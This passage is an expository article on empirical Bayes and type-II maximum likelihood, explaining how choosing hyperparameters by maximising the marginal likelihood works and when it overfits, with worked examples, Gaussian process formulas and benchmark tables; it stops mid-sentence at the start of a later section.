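# Overfitting the marginal likelihood when hyperparameters are learned from data

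## The marginal likelihood and how it is used to choose hyperparameters

The marginal likelihood of a statistical model is the probability that the model gives to a data set after averaging over the model's unknown parameters. Statisticians use it to compare whole models. In machine learning, its most common use is to set hyperparameters, the few numbers that fix a model's prior, such as how far the parameters are likely to be from zero. This practice is called type-II maximum likelihood or empirical Bayes. Its users often say it guards against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a data set along with the pattern, but it does so only under certain conditions.

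Suppose a model has parameters $w$, for instance the slope and intercept of a straight line. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability of the data $D$ if the parameters had the value $w$ (for continuous measurements, a probability density). The *prior* $p(w\mid h)$ is a distribution over $w$ that holds before any data arrive. The symbol $h$ stands for the *hyperparameters*, the quantities that set the prior or the noise level and that the analyst does not average over. Bayes' rule turns prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the distribution over $w$ once the data are in:

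$$p(w\mid D,h)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid h)}{p(D\mid h)},\qquad p(D\mid h)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid h)\,dw .$$

The denominator $p(D\mid h)$ is the marginal likelihood. It does not depend on $w$ and only makes the posterior integrate to one, so it can be ignored when fitting a single model with fixed $h$, but it matters when $h$ can vary. Type-II maximum likelihood chooses the $\hat h$ that maximizes $p(D\mid h)$ and substitutes it into the prior (and into the likelihood, if $h$ includes the noise level). It then computes the posterior and the predictions as though $\hat h$ had been known in advance.

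### Where the method comes from

The term "empirical Bayes" is older than the method it now usually describes, which is choosing hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins considered a problem that recurs many times, with a new parameter each time but always the same unknown prior. If the data are Poisson counts, the best estimate of the parameter behind a count of $x$ is $(x+1)$ times the overall probability of a count of $x+1$, divided by the overall probability of a count of $x$. Both probabilities can be estimated from past cases, so a statistician who sees a count of 2 multiplies the number of earlier 3s by three and divides by the number of earlier 2s. This method doesn't require specifying a prior or maximising anything.

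Choosing hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood is called type II maximum likelihood. I. J. Good named and studied the method in 1965, as Peña and Berger (2017) recount in *Restricted type II maximum likelihood priors on regression coefficients*. They treat it as one kind of empirical Bayes, since hyperparameters can also be estimated in other ways, such as matching moments. Ordinary, or type I, maximum likelihood applies only to models without random parameters, according to *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment* (2012). As Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) explain in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Good saw the type II method as a shortcut because, if $h$ has a very broad prior of its own, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood is roughly the most probable value of $h$ given the data.

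The physicist David MacKay brought the idea to machine learning in 1992. He called the marginal likelihood the "evidence" and the whole procedure the "evidence framework", which he credited to Steve Gull and John Skilling in *Bayesian Interpolation*. "Maximising the evidence" therefore means the same as type-II maximum likelihood. *A proof of consistency and model-selection optimality on the empirical Bayes method* (2022) also gives the names "model evidence", "type II likelihood" and "prior predictive distribution" for the marginal likelihood.

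Dennis Lindley objected to this approach. Polson and his co-authors open with his quip that the one thing worse than a frequentist is an empirical Bayesian. He complained that the empirical Bayesian looks at the data, picks a prior to suit them, and then computes a posterior as if the prior had been chosen before seeing the data. In 1981, he and John Deely set out the fully Bayesian alternative, which puts a proper prior on $h$ and averages over it too.

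### Three readings of one number

The integral above is the average likelihood of the data over values of $w$ drawn from the prior. A model has a high marginal likelihood if a good share of the parameter values its prior favours fit the data reasonably well. If only a small fraction of them fit, the marginal likelihood can be low even when that fraction fits very well.

The same number is also a running score of predictions. By the chain rule of probability,

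$$p(D\mid h)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},h),$$

so the marginal likelihood multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each data point after updating on the points before it. Changing the order of the data changes the individual factors and leaves the product alone. This is the reading that makes the marginal likelihood look like a test of prediction, since the model never sees a point before predicting it. It does assume that $h$ was fixed before the first point came in.

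For the remaining reading, rearrange Bayes' rule. At every value of $w$ with positive posterior density,

$$\log p(D\mid h)=\log p(D\mid w)-\log\frac{p(w\mid D,h)}{p(w\mid h)}.$$

The left side does not involve $w$, so averaging both sides over the posterior leaves it unchanged:

$$\log p(D\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid D,h)}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(w\mid D,h)\,\|\,p(w\mid h)\big).$$

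The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from posterior to prior, the average log ratio between the two densities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the posterior equals the prior. The log marginal likelihood is therefore the posterior's fit to the data minus its KL divergence from the prior. When the exact posterior cannot be computed, an approximate distribution can replace it on the right-hand side. The result is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which people often maximise instead.

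### The Occam factor

MacKay used a rougher version of the same decomposition. Suppose the posterior has a single peak at $\hat w$. The integral is then about the height of the peak times its width, and for a prior spread evenly over a range this gives

$$p(D\mid h)\;\approx\;p(D\mid\hat w)\times\frac{\text{width of the posterior}}{\text{width of the prior}}.$$

The ratio of widths is called the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor, the principle of avoiding needlessly complicated explanations. MacKay suggests picturing the model as a set of equally plausible submodels, only one of which remains plausible after the data are seen; the Occam factor is one over the number of submodels. The factor greatly reduces the marginal likelihood when a parameter has a broad prior and the data determine it precisely, and has no effect when the data leave the parameter's distribution unchanged.

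A model has a fixed total of probability to spread over the datasets it could generate, so a model that can generate more datasets tends to give each one less. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Bayesian model choice* illustrate this with dice. Someone picks a ten-sided die or a million-sided die with equal chance, rolls it and reports a 5. The probability of a 5 is one in ten on the small die and one in a million on the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of the small die. The same reasoning applies to regression models. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, both with standard normal priors on their coefficients, on data that lie on a line. Either model can reproduce the data exactly, but the straight-line model is far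 more likely to generate such data from its prior, because the polynomial's prior spreads its probability over a huge variety of wiggly curves.

The marginal likelihood penalizes a model for spreading its probability over many possible data sets, and the number of parameters can be a poor measure of that spread. MacKay fitted polynomials of increasing degree to noisy points and plotted the log marginal likelihood against the number of coefficients. It rose steeply while the polynomials were too simple, because the penalty for misfit grows in proportion to the number of data points. It fell gently once they were too complex, because the penalty there grows only with the number of coefficients times the logarithm of the number of data points. When he used evenly spaced bumps of a fixed width instead of polynomials, the decline disappeared. Adding more than about fifty bumps did not lower the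 log marginal likelihood, since the extra ones did not let the model produce any new curves.

If one of the candidate models generated the data, then its log marginal likelihood, averaged over the data sets it could have generated, is at least as high as that of any other fixed model. MacKay derives this theorem from Gibbs' inequality, which states that a KL divergence cannot be negative. The theorem does not apply to a model that someone adjusts after looking at the data, because that model is not fixed.

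### A worked example

Ten observations $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ come from a normal distribution with unknown mean $u$ and variance 1, and their average is 0.5. The prior on the parameter $u$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, which is the only hyperparameter.

The log-likelihood of $u$ is a constant minus $5(u-0.5)^2$, where the constant is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting value, $u=0.5$. Under the model the average of ten observations is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance $s^2+1/10$. Up to that same constant, the log marginal likelihood is therefore

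$$\log p(D\mid s^2)=-\tfrac12\log(1+10s^2)-\frac{2.5}{2(1+10s^2)} .$$

The posterior variance of $u$ is $s^2/(1+10s^2)$, so the posterior is narrower than the prior by a factor of $\sqrt{1+10s^2}$. The first term is therefore the logarithm of the Occam factor, and it falls as the prior widens. The second term rises, because an average of 0.5 is less extreme under a wider prior. Setting the derivative to zero gives $1+10s^2=2.5$, or $s^2=0.15$. Equivalently, the variance the model predicts for the average, $s^2+0.1$, should equal the squared observed average, 0.25.

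| Prior variance $s^2$ | Posterior mean of $u$ | Posterior variance of $u$ | Expected log-likelihood under the posterior | KL from posterior to prior | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.50 | 0.46 | −0.96 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | −0.46 | 0.85 | −1.31 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 2.96 | −3.46 |

With $s^2=0$ the prior fixes $u$ at zero, so the KL term is zero but the fit is poor. With $s^2=100$ the posterior mean is almost equal to the sample average, but the KL term outweighs the improvement in fit. At the optimal $s^2$ the posterior mean is 0.3, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.5. The learned prior pulls the estimate towards zero, which is the simplest form of the protection against overfitting.

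In the running-score reading, the loss at $s^2=100$ comes mostly from the model's wide prediction for the first observation. Before seeing any data, the model predicts that observation with a variance of 101, compared with 1.15 for the model with $s^2=0.15$. The extra width by itself lowers the log probability by about 2.2, out of a total gap of 2.5. By the tenth observation the two predictive variances are nearly equal, at 1.11 and 1.06.

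If the average had been within $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ of zero, the marginal likelihood would have been highest at $s^2=0$, and the posterior would have put all its probability on $u=0$. Even with the average at 0.5, the data are only about a third more probable at the optimum, $s^2=0.15$, than at $s^2=0$, because a single unknown mean gives very little information about the spread of the distribution it came from.

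### Gaussian processes

Most of the practical use of type-II maximum likelihood is in Gaussian process regression, where the unknown is a whole function. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Two ingredients fix it. The *mean function* $m(x)$ is the function around which the prior is centred, and the *kernel* $k(x,x')$ is the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. The usual first choice of kernel is the squared exponential,

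$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

in which the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far functions vary from the mean and the length-scale $\ell$ sets the distance over which function values stay correlated. Each observation is the function's value plus independent normal noise with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$.

Write $X$ for the $N$ training inputs, $y$ for the observed outputs, $K$ for the $N\times N$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $K_y=K+\sigma_n^2I$. At new inputs $X_*$ the posterior over function values is normal, with mean and covariance

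$$\mu_*=m(X_*)+K(X_*,X)\,K_y^{-1}\big(y-m(X)\big),$$
$$\Sigma_*=K(X_*,X_*)-K(X_*,X)\,K_y^{-1}K(X,X_*).$$

The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a correction that carries the residuals $y-m(X)$ over to nearby inputs. The predicted covariance is the prior covariance minus the part that the training points explain. It does not depend on the outputs $y$ once the hyperparameters are given, so the width of the error bars then depends only on where the observations are. The outputs can affect that width only through the choice of hyperparameters.

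Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give these formulas with the mean function set to zero, which is a common convention. With a general mean function, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(y\mid X,h)=\underbrace{-\tfrac12\,(y-m(X))^{\top}K_y^{-1}(y-m(X))}_{\text{data-fit term}}\;\underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\log|K_y|}_{\text{log-determinant term}}\;-\;\tfrac N2\log 2\pi .$$

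The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over all possible functions weighted by the prior. In its logarithm, the *data-fit term* measures how far the outputs lie from the mean function, scaled by the prior covariance. The *log-determinant term*, often called the complexity penalty, measures the volume of the region of possible outputs over which the prior spreads its probability. The larger this volume, the more thinly the probability is spread.

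Two data points are enough to show how the terms behave. Suppose each output has mean 0 and total variance 1, and the kernel gives them a correlation of $\rho$. If the outputs are 1 and 1, then with $\rho=0$ the data-fit term is −1 and the log-determinant term is 0. With $\rho=0.9$ the terms are −0.53 and +0.83. Both are higher because the prior now puts more probability density on outputs that agree. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the log-determinant term at $\rho=0.9$ is still +0.83, but the data-fit term falls to −10. Increasing the length-scale of a squared exponential kernel raises all such correlations. A very short length-scale would let the function fit every point, but it scores badly because it treats neighbouring outputs as unrelated, which makes the determinant large. A very long one makes the data-fit term worse when the outputs bend.

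The ten-observation example is a Gaussian process with a constant kernel $s^2$ and noise variance 1. The determinant of $K_y$ is therefore $1+10s^2$, and the two terms of the formula in the last section are the log-determinant term and the part of the data-fit term that depends on $s^2$.

### The case for choosing hyperparameters this way

Its advocates begin with convenience. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which holds out part of the data, fits the rest, scores the fit on the held-out part and repeats. That works well for one or two hyperparameters. With ten of them and five candidate values for each, a full grid has nearly ten million settings. The marginal likelihood needs no held-out data, as both the Edinburgh notes and a recent text, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), point out, and for Gaussian processes its gradient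 has a closed form. For any hyperparameter $\theta_j$ of the kernel or the noise,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_j}\log p(y\mid X,h)=\tfrac12\,r^{\top}K_y^{-1}\frac{\partial K_y}{\partial\theta_j}K_y^{-1}r-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(K_y^{-1}\frac{\partial K_y}{\partial\theta_j}\Big),\qquad r=y-m(X).$$

An optimiser can use this gradient to tune many hyperparameters at once. *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026) calls the procedure standard. Lotfi and colleagues criticise the method at length, but they grant that it often beats cross-validation and has become the default for learning kernels.

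*Large Discovery Models* (2026), a typical current example, uses a Gaussian process to approximate a resource-intensive objective during a search. After every new batch of observations, it refits the length-scales, output variance, noise variance and a constant prior mean by maximising the marginal likelihood with gradient methods. The constant is part of the mean function, but gives that function little flexibility. Peña and Berger call learning the whole prior mean this way an "extreme use" of the method, since it centres the prior on the likelihood.

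Rasmussen's Cambridge lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), state without qualification that "Occam's razor is automatic and avoids overfitting". The Edinburgh notes claim only that fitting a small number of hyperparameters to the marginal likelihood is less prone to overfitting than fitting everything to the likelihood, and add that overfitting can still happen.

MacKay argued that optimising a few hyperparameters should be harmless. He had at first shared Lindley's worry, because the method seemed to choose the prior after the data had arrived. He reasoned that the proper calculation averages the predictions over all values of $h$, weighting each by its posterior probability. If that posterior has a single peak, sharp enough that the predictions barely change across its width, then using the peak alone gives nearly the same answer.

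MacKay worked out how precisely the data determine the hyperparameter in linear models with normal noise. Let $\alpha$ be one over the prior variance of the parameters, and let $\gamma$ be the number of parameters that the data determine well, counting each as a fraction between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the data outweigh the prior. The uncertainty in $\log\alpha$ is then about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$. In *Hyperparameters*, a later paper on whether to optimise or integrate, MacKay judges that a $\gamma$ of about 3 is often enough, because it fixes $\alpha$ to within a factor of $e$ and changes of that size seldom matter for predictions. He also shows that when $\gamma$ is large, using the best $\alpha$ instead of integrating over it shifts the mean and spread of nearly every prediction by only a small fraction of its standard deviation. The exception is the direction in parameter space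 along the fitted parameter vector, where the error bars come out too narrow. In the ten-observation example $\gamma$ is only 0.6, which is why the optimum there was so shallow.

*Bayesian Interpolation* fits 37 noisy points with 60 fixed basis functions, so the model has more parameters than data points. A very large $\alpha$ flattens the curve, and a very small one makes it fit the noise. The marginal likelihood peaks at $\alpha = 2.5$, with an uncertainty interval from 1.3 to 5.0. The paper also finds the $\alpha$ with the lowest error on each of two test sets, both more than twice the size of the training set, and these two values differ by more than the width of that interval. On this problem, at least, the marginal likelihood gave a more stable estimate of $\alpha$ from the training data alone than test error did from a larger set of new data.

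MacKay also compared optimising the marginal likelihood with a rival method that integrates over $\alpha$ first and then maximises over the parameters. Suppose an experimenter measures four objects with noise of standard deviation 1 and gets readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Both methods give estimates close to 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, with error bars of 0.9. Adding four unmeasured objects to the problem does not change the estimates from optimising the marginal likelihood, as it should not, because the new objects provide no information. The rival method, however, shrinks its estimates for the measured objects to about 0.04 in size, with error bars of 0.11. It maximises a density in eight dimensions, which has a tall, thin spike near zero that contains almost none of the probability. The journal version, *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters* (MacKay, 1999),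 describes the error from optimising hyperparameters as negligible "under straightforward conditions".

He therefore recommended integrating over as many variables as possible and maximising over the few that remain. He wrote that hyperparameters were the natural ones to maximise over, because a model typically has far fewer hyperparameters than parameters.

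## What counts as overfitting the marginal likelihood

MacKay's argument for maximising over hyperparameters assumes that there are few of them and that the data determine them well. Where either assumption fails, the highest marginal likelihood may go to a value that merely happens to suit the sample. Suppose an analyst chooses $\hat h$ by maximising $\log p(D\mid h)$. The choice overfits the marginal likelihood when both of these conditions hold:

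- The value $\log p(D\mid\hat h)$ is higher than the log marginal likelihood that $\hat h$ would get, on average, on a fresh data set of the same size from the same source.
- Some other value $h'$ has a lower marginal likelihood on $D$, yet the model with $h'$ predicts new observations better after updating on $D$.

Fresh data can mean further observations of the same unknown function or, in a simulation that draws the function at random, a new draw.

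The first condition means little by itself, because maximising guarantees it on average:

$$\mathbb E_D\big[\max_h \log p(D\mid h)\big]\;\ge\;\max_h\,\mathbb E_D\big[\log p(D\mid h)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{D,D'}\big[\log p(D'\mid\hat h(D))\big].$$

The left side is the average score of a value chosen separately for each data set, the middle is the best average score any single value can reach, and the right side is the average score, on new data $D'$, of a value chosen on $D$. By large-sample theory, the gap between the left and right sides is about one unit of log probability per hyperparameter when there are many independent observations. Half of it arises because maximising raises the score on the observed data, and half because the chosen value is slightly wrong for new data. A gap of that size usually does no harm with two or three hyperparameters, and the second condition picks out the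 cases where it does.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, define overfitting similarly, as optimising a selection criterion past the point where performance on new data starts to decline. They demonstrated it with cross-validation on an artificial classification problem, using kernel ridge regression with a separate length-scale for each input. The output of this classifier has the same form as a Gaussian process's predicted mean. They generated 1,000 training sets of 64 points and tuned the hyperparameters on each. The cross-validation error fell throughout the optimisation, while the average error on new data fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then climbed slowly. The model itself was adequate, since with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters tuned on the true error, it misclassified 12.50% of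 cases, against a theoretical minimum of 12.38%.

### Failures that can look the same

Cawley and Talbot split the error of a selection criterion into bias and variance. Variance is how much the criterion changes from one sample to the next. It causes overfitting because optimising the criterion also fits the peculiarities of the sample. Bias is the error that remains on average over samples. A biased criterion can have its optimum in the wrong place for every sample of a given size.

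The marginal likelihood can be biased in this sense even when nobody has tuned a prior. Lotfi and colleagues show this with a Fourier series,

$$f(x)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(a_d\sin(dx)+b_d\cos(dx)\big).$$

They drew the coefficients of an order-9 series from normal distributions with standard deviation $1/d^2$, so that the higher frequencies contributed little. They took 100 points between 0 and 1 and added noise with standard deviation 0.1. They compared two models, one of order 3 and one of order 9, both with standard normal priors on every coefficient. The order-9 model contains the true function and fitted it much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, lower than the order-3 model's 53.8.

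The order-9 model scores lower than the order-3 model because of its first few one-step-ahead predictions. Under a standard normal prior, each frequency adds a variance of exactly 1 to the function at every input, because $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$. The order-9 model therefore predicts the first observation with a variance of about 9, and the order-3 model with a variance of about 3, while the functions that generate the data have a variance of about 1.1. The extra width alone lowers the first term of the order-9 model's running score by about 0.55 relative to the order-3 model's. The order-9 model also has eighteen coefficients to estimate instead of six, so its next few predictions are too wide as well.

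Lotfi and colleagues averaged the terms over 200 orderings of the data. With fewer than about 50 observations, the order-3 model predicted the next point better and had the higher marginal likelihood. Beyond 50, the order-9 model predicted better, but its marginal likelihood still included its poor early predictions and did not catch up until 297 observations. Between about 50 and 296 observations, choosing by marginal likelihood would have picked the model that predicts worse.

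This is a failure of selection, but it does not fit the definition of overfitting. The order-3 model did not get its high score by adapting to quirks of the sample. The gap is 25 units, so the models would very probably rank the same way on another 100 points from the same function.

A defender of the marginal likelihood can fairly blame the standard normal prior, which at the ninth frequency is 81 times wider than the distribution that produced the coefficient. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order-9 model a prior with the correct standard deviations, its marginal likelihood became comparable to the order-3 model's, and its fit barely changed. This fits MacKay's earlier advice to look for a better model when marginal likelihood and performance on new data disagree. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a good prior makes the problem less severe, but reply that people use model selection because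 they do not know which prior is reasonable, and that searching more widely for high marginal likelihood can itself cause overfitting. They propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early terms of the sum and in this experiment was higher for the order-9 model.

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post responding to their work, treats the disagreement as one about what to measure. The full marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicts a whole sequence from the first observation on, while cross-validation measures how well it predicts one more observation given most of the data, which is usually closer to what a user wants. The post also constructs a small linear regression in which the full marginal likelihood, the conditional version and cross-validation all fail to identify the model that will predict best.

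**Errors of approximation** are separate from overfitting. The marginal likelihood can be computed exactly in only a few cases, such as Gaussian process regression, and maximising a poor approximation can give bad hyperparameters even when maximising the exact value would not. The Laplace approximation, for example, replaces the posterior with a single normal distribution centred on one of its peaks. Lotfi and colleagues tried it on a model in which an observation is normal with mean $\sin(w)$ and variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Because the sine repeats, a wider prior includes more equally good values of $w$ along with more bad ones, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant as $\alpha$ grows. The Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it keeps falling as the prior density at that peak shrinks. Tuning $\alpha$ on this estimate would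 give a prior that is too narrow.

A variational bound has a related weakness. It is lower than the log marginal likelihood by the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one, and this gap depends on the hyperparameters. Maximising the bound therefore favours hyperparameters whose exact posterior the approximation can match.

Even Gaussian process regression needs approximations on large data sets. A common one is to solve the matrix equations by conjugate gradients, an iterative method, and stop early. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) shows that stopping early understates the misfit to the data and overstates the log-determinant. On a toy problem the resulting length-scales were too long, which is also a symptom of overfitting the exact marginal likelihood. More computation on the same data can distinguish the two causes, because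 it removes approximation error but not overfitting.

**A poor local optimum** is easier to recognise. The marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process can have several peaks. One may correspond to a quickly varying function with little noise, and another to a slowly varying function with a lot of noise. An optimiser that starts near the lower peak may stay there. Restarting it elsewhere can find a higher marginal likelihood, which usually comes with better predictions. Under overfitting, the setting with the higher marginal likelihood predicts worse.

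### When overfitting makes the function too smooth

Overfitting the marginal likelihood can produce a function that underfits the data as well as one that follows the noise, because a criterion that varies from sample to sample can err in either direction. Cawley and Talbot illustrated the general point by training a classifier on a fixed set of 256 points and choosing its two hyperparameters on different validation sets of 64 points. Depending on the validation set, the resulting classifier ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted.

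For Gaussian processes the marginal likelihood errs more often towards smoothness, and the reason shows most clearly when the kernel has no constraints at all. Take a zero mean function and let $K_y$ be any valid covariance matrix. Try

$$K_y=yy^{\top}+\varepsilon I ,$$

where $y$ is the vector of $N\ge2$ observed outputs and $\varepsilon$ is small. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the data-fit term tends to $-\tfrac12$. The log-determinant term is $-\tfrac12\log(\|y\|^2+\varepsilon)-\tfrac{N-1}{2}\log\varepsilon$, which grows without limit. The best covariance matrix is therefore the empirical one, $yy^{\top}$, under which the only possible outputs are multiples of those that actually occurred. It treats every pair of outputs as perfectly correlated, positively or negatively. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, note that if one simulates data from a known kernel, $yy^{\top}$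 will usually look nothing like the true covariance matrix, although even a small number of independent draws can be enough to recover it. Most regression problems supply one draw.

A squared exponential kernel cannot reproduce $yy^{\top}$, but lengthening its length-scale moves the covariance matrix towards one whose entries are all equal. That matrix is degenerate in the same way, with one large eigenvalue and the rest near zero. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the learned length-scale is therefore biased upwards. To measure this bias, they followed an earlier experiment by Wilson and colleagues and generated 100 data sets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4, with inputs at the integers from 1 to 150. For each data set they maximised the marginal likelihood on the first $n$ points, for every $n$, adjusting only the length-scale. The average estimate was too long, especially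 for $n$ below 20, and it approached the true value as $n$ grew. The conditional marginal likelihood gave almost the same curve.

The design of the experiment excludes the failures described above. The data came from the model, so the prior was correct. The marginal likelihood was exact, and the optimiser started at the true value of 4, which makes a poor local optimum unlikely. By Gibbs' inequality, no fixed length-scale scores higher on fresh data, on average, than the one that generated them, and none is better on average for predicting the next point. Both conditions of the definition therefore hold on average. The resulting function is too stiff and fits the training data worse than it should, whereas overfitting an ordinary likelihood makes the training fit too close.

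The marginal likelihood can be overfitted with only two observations. Suppose two inputs are one unit apart, their outputs are 1 and 0.9, and there is no noise. The marginal likelihood is then highest at a correlation of about 0.995, which for a squared exponential kernel means a length-scale of about 10. But two outputs whose true correlation is only 0.5, corresponding to a length-scale of 0.85, fall within 0.1 of each other about 8% of the time, and whenever they do, the estimated length-scale is more than ten times too long.

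If the outputs are exactly equal, there is no finite maximum. In the earlier example with outputs of 1 and 1, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 lifts the sum of the two terms from 0.30 to 1.46 and then 2.61, and it goes on rising. Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, turned this piece of folklore into a theorem. Their main result has these conditions:

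- The observations are free of noise, and there are at least two of them.
- The kernel depends only on the difference between inputs, and its Fourier transform decays polynomially. The Matérn kernels, a widely used family that gives rougher functions than the squared exponential, satisfy this.
- Every output differs from the prior mean function by the same constant $c$.

The length-scale estimate is then infinite. In the limit, the predicted mean is $m(x)+c$ and the predicted variance is zero at every input, so two equal readings are enough to remove all predicted uncertainty about the function. A separate theorem covers infinitely smooth kernels, such as the squared exponential, in one input dimension.

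The estimate is finite if the outputs do not all differ from the mean function by the same constant, but predictions near the degenerate case can still be extremely sensitive to the data. Karvonen and Oates construct pairs of data sets that become ever more alike while the corresponding predictive distributions move as far apart as two distributions can be. This is what "ill-posed" means in their title. Estimating the signal variance along with the length-scale does not help, unless the constant is zero, in which case the estimates are degenerate anyway. Fitting the coefficients of a parametric mean function does not help either. Choosing the length-scale by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each point from all the others, also gives an infinite value.

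Two computer simulations of the same physical process can differ by a fixed amount, and a search for the maximum of an unknown function can begin on a flat stretch. If the function really is constant, the degenerate prediction is correct, but a few equal values are not enough to show that it is constant.

Including observation noise in the model restores well-posedness, provided the length-scale estimate varies continuously with the data. For a kernel with signal variance 1 and noise variance $\delta^2$, the predicted variance at an infinite length-scale is $1/(1+n/\delta^2)$, which is the posterior variance of a single constant after $n$ noisy readings. The length-scale estimate can still be infinite. In a numerical example by Karvonen and Oates with three data points, it became infinite once the assumed noise was large enough, and the closer the data were to constant, the less noise this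 took.

The importance of the length-scale bias is disputed. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), part of an argument about kernels built on neural networks, objects that in practice people do not end up with particularly large length-scales, even in noise-free regression, because the data-fit term prevents it. The theorem supports this for data that vary, because as the length-scale grows, the data-fit penalty increases polynomially and the reward from the log-determinant only logarithmically. The simulations also support it, since the bias was most pronounced below 20 points and disappeared as data accumulated. The objection therefore holds for data sets of ordinary size and a kernel with few hyperparameters, but is weaker when the data set is very small.

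### How few hyperparameters is few enough

Marion and Saad (1996), in *Finite-size effects in Bayesian model selection and generalization*, studied a linear problem that the model could learn perfectly. Even then, for problems of finite size, hyperparameters chosen by marginal likelihood did not give the best predictions on new data. In their simulations, hyperparameters chosen by cross-validation correlated more strongly with the best ones. They also found that the marginal likelihood could become a reliable alternative that needs less computation when the input dimension was large enough. That fits MacKay's estimate of how precisely the data fix $\alpha$, since a problem with more inputs can have more well-determined parameters.

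Cawley and Talbot provide the broadest evidence on real data. They fitted Gaussian process classifiers to thirteen benchmark problems, each with 100 random splits into training and test data (20 for the two largest), and set the hyperparameters by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood. They compared a model with one length-scale shared by all inputs to a model with a separate length-scale for each input. The shared model is a special case of the separate one, so the separate model should reach a marginal likelihood at least as high. It did so on all thirteen problems, but its test error was higher on nine of them.

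By the rule of thumb of one unit per hyperparameter, the richer kernel should keep its advantage on fresh data only if its gain in log marginal likelihood exceeds the number of extra length-scales. The table orders the problems by the ratio of the gain to that number.

| Problem | Training points | Extra length-scales | Gain in log marginal likelihood | Test error, one length-scale (%) | Test error, one per input (%) |
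|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | 1,300 | 17 | 81.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| splice | 1,000 | 59 | 122.7 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| thyroid | 140 | 4 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| ringnorm | 400 | 19 | 29.9 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| flare solar | 666 | 8 | 10.3 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| diabetis | 468 | 7 | 7.9 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| waveform | 400 | 20 | 14.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| german | 700 | 19 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| heart | 170 | 12 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
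| banana | 400 | 1 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| breast cancer | 200 | 8 | 3.4 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| titanic | 150 | 2 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| twonorm | 400 | 19 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The richer kernel had the higher error on all seven problems where the gain is smaller than the number of extra length-scales, though the difference is negligible on banana and titanic. On heart, with 170 training points, the gain of 5.7 is close to the six units that twelve useless length-scales would produce by chance, and the error rose by three percentage points. The gain is above the threshold on all four problems where the richer kernel did better. The rule is only approximate here because it comes from large-sample theory and the marginal likelihoods are approximations.

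Ringnorm is an exception because its gain in marginal likelihood is well above the threshold, yet its error nearly doubled. Cawley and Talbot count it as overfitting along with the others, but a gain that large would probably recur on fresh data, so ringnorm looks more like the Fourier example. An inaccurate approximation could also explain the higher error.

They ran the same comparison for kernel ridge regression tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation, where the extra length-scales usually did more damage. The error rose from 16.7% to 22.8% on heart and from 23.5% to 25.8% on german. *Preventing Over-Fitting During Model Selection via Bayesian Regularisation of the Hyper-Parameters* (Cawley and Talbot, 2007) had already traced this weakness to the high variance of leave-one-out estimates. The comparison is loose because the two classifiers differ in more than the tuning criterion. Still,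 it suggests that the marginal likelihood gives some protection against overfitting even with ten or twenty hyperparameters, but too little to make the extra length-scales worthwhile on most of these problems.

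## Why a prior concentrated on the best fit scores highest

In the ten-observation example, the prior stayed centred on zero, so it could reach a good fit only by spreading out, and the Occam factor penalised the extra width. If the hyperparameters can also move the prior, it can be centred on the good fit without spreading out.

### The limiting result

Let $\hat w$ be the parameter value with the highest likelihood. For any prior at all,

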